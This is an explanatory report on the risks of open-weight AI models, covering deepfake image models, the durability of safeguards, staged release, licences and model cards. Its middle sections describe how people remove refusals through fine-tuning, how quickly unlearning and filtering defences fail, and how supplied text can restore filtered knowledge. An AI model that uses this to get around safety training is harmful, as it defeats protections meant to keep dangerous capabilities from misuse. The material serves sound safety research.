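Open image generators have a much clearer record of harm, but the risk was already serious before they existed. People had long used Photoshop, and later face-swapping software, to make sexual images of others without consent. By 2020, one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Open models gave users the ability to specialise them. Someone can fine-tune an image generator on photographs of a particular woman and publish the result as a small file. Anyone with the original model can add that file and produce new pictures of her, without any skill in photo editing. The owner of a closed service can choose to enforce a rule against this.

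*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people on the hosting platforms Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the models, and they ranged from international celebrities to people with small followings on Instagram. Someone with a good consumer computer could make such a model from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

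These download counts are an inexact measure of the harm. They could overstate it, because one person may download the same file several times and some users will have made harmless portraits, although many of the models carried labels that advertised sexual content. They could also understate it, because one download is enough to make any number of images and the counts leave out models that people share privately. Even if only a small fraction of the downloads led to abuse, that would still be hundreds of thousands of downloads.

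This evidence, unlike the cyber tests, shows what people have done with open models, and much of that would have been hard to do with the alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was considerable and would be difficult to defend against. They saw no realistic way to stop the general models from spreading, because many image generators run on a laptop or even a phone, but they thought it feasible to act against the specialised files and the places where people share the images. Some platforms have since banned models of real people.

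Sexual images of children raise the same problem in a worse form. Laws already forbid them, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated material could overwhelm the police who investigate it. Investigators may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist while a real one needs help.

### What the evidence supports for each threat

The findings differ so much between threats that a single verdict on open release would be misleading.

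| Threat | Does open release add to it? | What would improve the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Yes, considerably | Counts of images and victims, as well as downloads |
| Cyberattacks | Probably, since attackers now use open models and the best ones are only months behind; the amount of extra damage is unknown | Records of which models attackers used, and whether they had alternatives |
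| Fraud | Perhaps a little; most documented cases involve closed models, but open ones are harder to detect | Evidence from seized computers and hosting companies |
| Biological weapons | Mid-2025 models gave beginners no significant help; the effect of current models is unknown | Trials with current open models and more skilled participants |

The developer of an image generator can therefore expect some people to use it for abuse and should plan for it before release. For a language model with strong hacking skills, the decision to release has to rest mostly on tests of what the model can do, because useful crime data will arrive only after the weights are public. The evidence on biology is weakest where the possible harm is greatest, so a developer who waits for proof of harm might not get it until after an attack.

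## Whether safeguards can last in a model that anyone can alter

A developer that expects some people to misuse its model can try to publish a version that refuses to help them or lacks the ability to. For this to work, the safeguard has to be in the weights, and it has to survive further training by people who want to remove it.

### Filters and refusals

When someone uses a closed model, separate programs usually check the conversation. One may scan the request before it reaches the model, and another the answer before it reaches the user. If either detects something like instructions for a nerve agent, the company can block the exchange. A person who downloads only the model's weights doesn't get these filters. A developer can publish its filters too, but nobody has to run them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,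 call such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. Tse and colleagues still recommend them, because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled attackers and give honest companies something to build on.

A model's refusals are stored in its weights, so they come with the download, but developers add them late in training. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which it learns from trillions of words of text that may include material on poisons and pathogens. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of late training typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may therefore still contain the information.

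People with modest skills and a small budget can remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately disabled the safeguards in thousands of text models.

People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusals, so a hospital that trains a model on its discharge letters could make it less safe without noticing. They also cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models get larger.

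### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model never learned some piece of dangerous knowledge, an attacker can't uncover it and has to teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how hard that would be. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms common in research relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. In a less strict version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering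 used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with harmless questions that required knowledge that overlaps with weapons work, such as virology techniques. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. On other subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on the kind of scientific papers that the filter had removed. Each training step adjusted the weights once, using a batch of 16 passages. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, whereas defences added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

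The attack's 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two AI chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think a shortage of suitable text may be the bigger obstacle. The papers and test questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than this harmless substitute. People have to register to download those papers, and O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text that their filter removed. But a single attacker with the right documents could retrain the model and post it for everyone else.

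It is unclear how well filtering works in larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in this experiment. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from models trained on protein sequences instead of human writing. Removing viral proteins from their training data made them worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. However, the largest had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi. Casper and colleagues point out that bigger models, which learn more from each example, might need stricter filtering. A model might also piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that each look harmless.

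Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. For gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works may depend on the details. A developer may also discover a filtering mistake only after a long and expensive training run, and have to start again.

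### What filtering cannot do

A user can give a filtered model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a summary of the relevant paper. Someone with a textbook or a search tool could supply such information too.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact. In a long project, much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for and how the pieces fit together. A model might help with that, though a filtered one might do it badly. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and suspect the same is true of models. They knew of no test of this in large models.

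Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or obedient from almost anything. If so, filtering won't do much to prevent fraud, since a scam letter requires fluent writing but no rare knowledge.

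Hacking skills are hard to filter out of a model because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. A thorough filter would make the model less useful to defenders. A milder one may leave most of the skill in place, as Moonshot's did in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Training a model to forget

Filtering training data cannot help a developer that has already trained its model. Such a developer can instead try "unlearning", which means training the finished model further to suppress something it knows. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up and is meant to leave it unchanged otherwise. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in a passage that the user supplied, which filtering could not do. But further training undid circuit breaking much more easily than it undid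 filtering. Models with both defences resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone. None of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that even the best unlearning methods designed to resist alteration withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training when outside teams tested them. The figure comes from Casper and colleagues and is not a separate measurement.

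Inventors of these methods often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Those figures can't be compared directly with a count of training steps, since one step can use many examples, but Casper and colleagues consider the results from outside tests much less impressive. Methods that withstand more training tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

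Unlearning seems to hide knowledge instead of deleting it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which leading unlearning methods failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make it harder to train the correct facts into a model than if it had learned nothing on the subject. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions.

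A newer idea is to store a dangerous skill in a separate part of the model during pretraining and leave that part out of the published version. The developer could then keep the complete model for vetted users. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Attacking a model before publishing it

If safeguards may not last, a developer should find out what its model could do without them. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers tested this by making deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

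OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then gave one version extra training in biology, which included expert material and practice in using a web browser, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions. It did not publish either version.

Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. For biology, they also compared them with three leading open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

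| Test area | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the strongest, though some differences were within the margin of error |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model, the only one tested |
| Hacking | Worse | Not compared |

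The biology version still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra hacking practice made little difference. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability in either field, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal safety group concluded that attackers could not. OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one other open-weight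 model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss, so the company expected a small increase in risk at most. Wallace and colleagues state that their findings contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models without retraining those models or giving them the same tools, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. This made the comparison stricter on gpt-oss than it had to be. But OpenAI was also judging its own product against a threshold it had set.

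Few developers have followed its example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues still described the practice as uncommon.

### What a test at release misses

Published weights stay the same, but people can later combine them with better software. Wallace and colleagues gave their models little more than a browser and a command line. They acknowledge that more elaborate systems, in which one agent divides a task among several others, can perform better. An attacker in 2027 could run the 2025 weights in a system that didn't exist when OpenAI tested them.

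Training methods also improve. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had come out in June 2026. All the improvement came from further training. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights of GLM-5.2 were public, so another team with similar expertise and computers could have attempted the same training.

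OpenAI found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. That result was probably correct for the model and the methods OpenAI used, but Z.ai's experience a year later shows that a determined developer can sometimes get much more out of existing weights. A worst-case test can show that a model is at least as dangerous as the test found, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could never become more dangerous.

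OpenAI was comfortable publishing gpt-oss partly because other open models were nearly as capable in biology, and the next developer can make the same argument by citing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up this way, and recommend considering a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

Developers can repeat their tests as tools improve, but by March 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. By then, OpenAI could have done little with a worrying result except use it to decide what to publish next.

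### Releasing in stages

Some developers delay release to learn more before they give up control. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so the company published only the smallest version, less than a tenth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own version of the full-sized model.

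OpenAI used those nine months to study how people used the smaller models, and it could have withheld the larger ones if the results had been bad. But once someone else had published a similar model, holding back the original gave little protection. The widespread machine-written propaganda that people had feared did not appear that year. This could mean that the caution was unnecessary, or only that the model was not yet good enough to be worth misusing.

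Z.ai's delay in 2026 was much shorter. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let selected security partners try the model. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and its service for programmers, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the delay applied only to copies that Z.ai could not supervise. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

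Eleven days gives people some time to fix software. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the core of Linux. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Attackers could no longer use the new weights to exploit any flaw that people patched before 25 August. But eleven days is very little time for a hospital to secure its systems if even four months is short.

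Using the delay to strengthen refusals is less promising because safeguards added at the last minute are the easiest to remove. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release. Anthropic's researchers tested the model in September and found its safeguards weak.

Delaying the release of a model's weights also lets the developer watch for unexpected kinds of misuse while customers use the model through the company's own service, and reconsider the release. This helps only if the developer is willing to change its mind. Z.ai announced the release date together with the tests, which left little time to respond to a bad result. Under a stronger policy, the developer would state in advance which findings would stop publication, and publish the weights only if the tests did not produce them.

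OpenAI and Anthropic use a more lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models with the strongest hacking skills. An open-weight developer can imitate this through gated access, which means giving the weights only to approved people. This keeps some of the benefits of outside research, but one leak can end the restriction, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. Approved users may also have to accept licence terms, but these would not stop someone who had already decided to leak the files.

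Technical versions of gated access try to avoid handing over a complete model. A developer could publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own server, so that users need both parts to get an answer. This makes the model slow, because the two computers have to communicate for every word it generates. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part, especially if it is small. A developer could also encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Casper and colleagues report that this is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the leading open-weight models have trillions.

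### Problems that remain unsolved

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems, including whether developers can make a model resistant enough to tampering to matter. Even when a safeguard survives thousands of training steps, that much training may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A shortage of dangerous training text might still stop most attackers, as O'Brien and colleagues hope, but no one has measured how much protection it gives.

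Researchers also lack an agreed way to test safeguards. Most studies test them by fine-tuning the model, but people can also alter a model by merging it with another or compressing it. A defence that survives one kind of alteration may fail against another, and testing every combination would take too much computing. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to state a wider margin of uncertainty in risk estimates for open-weight models than for models they offer only through their own service.

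Testing the original model also provides little information about its many derivatives. Hosting platforms already struggle to find models that break their rules, and retraining each one to see what it could become would be very expensive. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights to help trace altered copies, but people who know about such marks can remove them with some effort.

If a published model turns out to be too dangerous, Tse and colleagues leave the response to others, including hosting platforms and the people who defend computer systems or public health.

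## Whether licences and model cards reach the people who use a model

A developer that cannot build a lasting safeguard into a model's weights can still tell people how they may use the model. It can do this through a licence, an acceptable use policy and a model card that describes the model and its risks. These documents can work only if people who download the model, or a version someone else has altered, can find them and have some reason to obey them.

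### What people find on the download page

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What came with the model | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
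| A permissive licence, such as Apache or MIT | 307 | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every model has a card, but Hugging Face's template makes the sections on bias, risks and limitations optional. Many cards give only a general warning, for example that the model may generate harmful content. Chae and colleagues complain that such warnings leave out what the developer tested, how the model failed and under what conditions. Cards also rarely disclose in any standard way whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs, so users cannot tell where its tendency to refuse or comply came from.

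*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found some more specific cards, which warned against using a model in safety-critical systems, without human supervision, or in a finished product when the model was meant only for research. Such warnings are useful to a hospital choosing a model, but they don't stop someone who intends to commit fraud.

Chae and colleagues counted words related to safety and governance in each model's documentation and found that the counts had almost no relation to downloads. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, even though more people depend on popular models and could complain about gaps. The developer's identity mattered much more. Models from Meta and Google tended to have many such words, while Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Developers seem to document their models according to their own habits, and users download the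 models either way.

Counting words is a crude test, because a card that mentions biological weapons once scores the same whether it describes an experiment or repeats a disclaimer. The sample also contains only very popular models, so it cannot show whether they are better documented than the millions of obscure ones.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A licence gives permission to copy a protected work, which is normally illegal without it. The developer can therefore set conditions, such as not using the model for surveillance, and withdraw permission from anyone who breaks them. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, people who have them need no permission to copy them, so the developer has nothing to withdraw.

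Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think American copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) gives two main reasons. First, copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office will not register material that a machine produces without a person's creative control. Engineers choose a model's training data and methods, but an automated process sets the weights. Second, copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights work much like a procedure for turning an input into an output.

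A developer could argue that its model is a kind of database of the training data. But developers mostly took that data from other people, and when those people sue, developers tend to argue that their models don't normally store copies of it. Copyright probably protects the code that runs a model, but that helps the developer little, because other programmers can write their own.

No court has settled the question. Henderson and Lemley write about American law, but they cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canada and the European Union. If they are right, the Responsible AI Licenses have to rely on contract law alone, without copyright.

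### Whether the user has agreed to anything

A contract can restrict how people use something that copyright doesn't protect, but only if they accepted the contract. American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which people must actively accept before they continue. Courts are much more sceptical of "browsewrap" terms, which a site posts behind a link and treats every visitor as having accepted. Many sites use something in between, a notice beside the sign-in button that continuing means accepting the terms.

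Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official page, so it can reasonably claim to have a contract with them. Its claim against everyone else is weaker, because a contract binds only those who made it, and people regularly upload copies of open-weight models elsewhere with the terms altered or missing. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary voice project, makes every visitor accept its rule against copying voices without consent, and a volunteer then posts the files on another site without the rule. A swindler who downloads them there never accepted the rule, so Heron's only contract claim may be against the volunteer.

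Even a contract that someone knowingly accepted may be unenforceable in the United States, because federal copyright law can override state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The lyrics site Genius, which did not own the lyrics it transcribed, accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying the transcriptions. The federal appeals court in New York sided with Google. Other appeals courts have been far more willing to enforce such contracts, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the split.

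Henderson and Lemley expect a ban on using a model to build a competing one to be the hardest term to enforce, because it restricts copying and competition. They think a narrow, specific ban on a harmful use is more likely to be enforceable, at least against someone who accepted it directly. This favours precise drafting like BigCode's over a general ban on "disparaging" people.

### When a permissive licence comes with a separate policy

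Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. It also has a usage policy on its website that forbids certain uses. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample that Chae and colleagues studied, but neither their model cards nor their licences mentioned the policy, so the study counted them as having no usage policy.

Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face may therefore never learn that the policy exists, and anyone who does can still point to the licence. Chae and colleagues explain that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, lists everything people must do when they redistribute the work, and doesn't require them to accept anything before using it. They conclude that the licence will often override a policy published beside it. A company that wants to use Qwen for something the policy forbids would have a strong argument that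 Alibaba had already permitted it.

One proposal is to rewrite Apache 2.0 for models. The new licence would cover rights other than copyright, include the acceptable use policy as an attachment, and replace the usual copyright notice with the model card. This would remove the contradiction and show the policy to more people. But the licence would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and developers would still have to find the people who broke its terms.

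### The missing court case

No court appears to have enforced a use restriction on an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no model developer had tried to enforce such terms by seeking damages or a court order, although companies with closed services had suspended accounts. They had seen companies threaten to enforce their terms, but these threats do not establish whether the terms are valid.

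The nearest cases involve data and code. Fastcase, which supplies legal data, sued the legal AI company Alexi over the limits in a data licence. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for its generative AI product, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025). Separately, software developers sued the makers of AI coding tools, claiming that they had broken open-source licences. The judge dismissed some claims and let those for breach of contract proceed, without deciding whether they were valid, as reported in National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. Both disputes concern material used to make an AI system, so neither can settle whether a developer may control what people do with a model's weights.

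AI companies have a reason not to test their own terms in court. Many trained their models on text from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. A company that persuaded a judge to enforce its own terms strictly would help the websites that are suing it.

In the best-known breach of a model's terms, the developer could do little even though the violators had identified themselves. Meta's policy for Llama forbade military use and espionage. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had published a paper describing how they adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back, and an American court order would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute.

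Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. Meta was entitled to make this exception, since a licensor can waive its own rules. But the policy had seemed to prohibit all military use, and in effect it now prohibited only military use that Meta had not approved.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 targets companies that are easier to find. Very large companies must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. According to noze, the licence exempts products that use the model only for particular features and services that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else. For almost everyone except the biggest cloud companies, it works like the permissive MIT licence.

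Those cloud companies have a lot to lose from a public dispute with Z.ai, so many would probably comply. They also host models for large numbers of customers, and a review could push them to watch for abuse. But Z.ai sells access to GLM too, and it could use an open-ended power of review to delay its rivals. The clause does nothing about a criminal who runs the model on rented chips, and it doesn't cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which can also build working exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released Flash under the MIT licence.

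### How restrictions disappear as people alter models

Many people use a version of a model that someone else has fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed. The new version keeps most of the original's abilities, but the licence terms carry over only if the person who made it copies them onto its page.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used tags, model cards and page names to trace which models were built from which others. They then used a program to search each licence for restrictions on use. They found 1,916 models with restrictions at the head of a family, and these had 133,812 descendants within ten steps of derivation.

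The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. If each new version keeps the terms with the same probability, that probability is about 0.59, and a chain of *n* versions keeps them with a probability of about 0.59 to the power *n*.

Suppose someone fine-tunes Heron's voice model for Welsh, a second person merges the result with another model, and a third compresses it to fit on a phone. At the measured rate of 59% per step, the chance that the phone version still shows Heron's rule about consent is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or about 20%. The table compares the 59% rate with that of a more careful community, where nine in ten developers pass the terms on.

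| Steps from the original | Still restricted if 59% pass the terms on | Still restricted if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
| 3 | 20 in 100 | 73 in 100 |
| 5 | 7 in 100 | 59 in 100 |
| 7 | 2 in 100 | 48 in 100 |

For 80% of models to keep the terms after seven steps, about 97% of developers would have to copy them at each step. The formula assumes the same rate at every step and ignores the occasional developer who restores dropped terms. Still, a curve of this shape fitted the overall data closely, and the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed large losses.

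Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records if any restriction applied to a model. They call the point at which this becomes impossible for at least 80% of descendants the "governance horizon", and they put it at seven steps. That figure makes the problem sound more distant than it is, because only 38% of models had clear enough records after a single step. The share then rose above half at times before falling to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. With a threshold of 60% instead of 80%, the horizon would have been one step.

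Licence information is lost mostly because people leave the licence field blank or upload a model without a licence file. They seem to replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one less often, at least when they merge models. This happened in 6.6% of merges that combined restricted and unrestricted models, and in 4.5% of merges where every parent model with a known licence status was restricted.

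Established companies can be careless with licences and credit too. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two cases from March 2026. The maker of the programming tool Cursor launched a feature built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten released a model based on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file. Both cases involved missing credit rather than forbidden uses, but deleting a licence file also prevents the next user from reading the terms in it.

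Even a careful developer can inherit a licence conflict from an earlier version of a model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) sets out rules for finding such conflicts in a line of models. One occurs when a RAIL model is followed by a version whose licence leaves out the required restrictions. A single conflict makes the whole line incompatible, including later versions by people who never saw the original terms.

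The horizon describes only what people can find out. A binding restriction still applies in law if somebody forgets to copy it, but a rule that nobody can find makes little difference to a user acting in good faith. The figures also come from one site at one time, and from a program that missed about 9% of restricted licences in a test.

Ordinary software seems to keep its licence terms better than AI models do. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main package library for the programming language Python, tracing packages that depend on others with strict copyleft licences. Licences became less strict over the first two steps in the chain of dependencies, then changed little. A Python package lists the packages it needs in a machine-readable file, so anyone can trace them and look up their licences. The comparison is loose, because copyleft does not restrict use and relying on a package differs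 from altering a model.

Hugging Face could fill in missing terms automatically. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, copying a parent model's terms to a model with none moved the horizon only when the platform did this for well over half of the models with unclear terms, because in many families no ancestor has clear terms to copy. Requiring models to declare a licence had an effect at a lower share. When the platform applied that rule to 75% of the models with unclear terms, the horizon moved from seven steps to about 20 on average. But the simulated platform marked a model as restricted whenever it found nothing to copy, so part of the improvement came from restrictions that no developer had chosen.

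All these methods depend on knowing which model came from which. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, published in November 2026, proposes a way to infer this from the models themselves and lists licence tracking among its uses. The method uses fine-tuning text to infer which of two models came first, because similar answers can show only that they are related. A model gets better at predicting the text it trains on, and a model made from it should inherit that improvement. A developer could use such a tool to show that an unlabelled model descends from its own, but would still need a term it could enforce.

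### Developers that have given up restrictions

Some developers have stopped using licences to restrict how people use their work. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI moved Dolma, a large collection of training text, from one of its risk-based ImpACT licences to a standard open-data licence. It published its OLMo language models under Apache 2.0. Google attached a list of prohibited uses to its early Gemma models but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. It presented the change as giving developers more flexibility and control.

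A familiar licence is easier for users to understand and for a company's lawyers to approve, as the people who wrote restrictive licences knew. In interviews for *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, one developer said that people struggle to tell altered licences apart, and another said that licensing was outside the team's expertise.

Permissive terms also appeal to customers who don't want a supplier judging their work. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. As *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, the US government can run that model on isolated, classified computers without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. Meta had to make an exception to its rules to offer Llama to the same customers.

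In January 2026, 17.8% of the 500 most popular models still had custom licences that included use restrictions. Two years earlier, RAIL licences covered 24% of all the models on Hugging Face that stated a licence, up from 1% in September 2022. The 17.8% and 24% figures come from different samples, so they don't show a decline. Much of the growth up to 2024 came from the many derivatives of Stable Diffusion, which used the same kind of licence as the original. Their licences are evidence that thousands of people passed the terms on, but don't show that those people read them.

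### Deterrence without lawsuits

Supporters of restrictions reply that a rule can change behaviour even if nobody sues to enforce it. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* argues that companies employ lawyers to ensure they comply with the licences they accept, including terms in open-source software. A bank's legal department is unlikely to approve a forbidden use just because copyright might not protect a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley largely agree. They expect companies to avoid an expensive lawsuit even if they would probably win it, and they cite research suggesting that people feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce.

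Meta's exception for defence work supports this argument, because American contractors would not have needed it if they had been ignoring the ban. The same policy failed to stop researchers at a Chinese military academy, so in practice it held back the users most willing to follow rules. That may be enough for ordinary companies, the main target of such licences.

Chae and colleagues also defend acceptable use policies as a way to establish shared expectations where lawsuits are impractical. They suggest measures that rely on hosting platforms more than on courts: making people acknowledge the safety information before they download a model, giving well-documented models more prominence, and letting users report violations.

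Restrictions can also deter legitimate researchers. The policy for Llama 3.2 forbids anyone to circumvent or remove the model's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research, yet researchers have to do this to test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms discourage careful researchers without stopping criminals, and they report that AI companies have threatened researchers whose results the companies disliked. They also suspect that companies will enforce terms that restrict competitors long before terms that restrict harmful uses, because only the former protect the companies' income.

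Nobody seems to have measured how much harm use restrictions prevent. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse of models with and without thorough documentation and policies, but acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to prove. For now, the case that restrictions deter misuse rests mostly on what is known about corporate lawyers. It is strongest for companies that download a model from its original page and read the terms, and weaker for people who use copies that omit them.

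## How open AI projects wrote their codes of conduct and charters

Licences and model cards are for people who use a finished model. For the people who build it, several open AI projects have adapted codes of conduct from ordinary open-source software, and some have written their own ethical charters.

### The Contributor Covenant

Coraline Ada Ehmke, the programmer who later created the Hippocratic License, wrote the Contributor Covenant, a ready-made code of conduct, in 2014. A project copies the text, adds an address for complaints and publishes the result alongside its code. Ehmke wanted to reduce harassment in open-source software, particularly of minorities, LGBT people and other under-represented groups.

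Version 1.2.0 of the Contributor Covenant's *Contributor Code of Conduct* promised everyone a harassment-free experience regardless of gender, race, disability, religion or level of experience. Maintainers, the people who run a project, could permanently lose their place on it if they failed to follow or enforce the code. Version 2.1 no longer contains that penalty, but it sets out escalating sanctions for members who break the rules.

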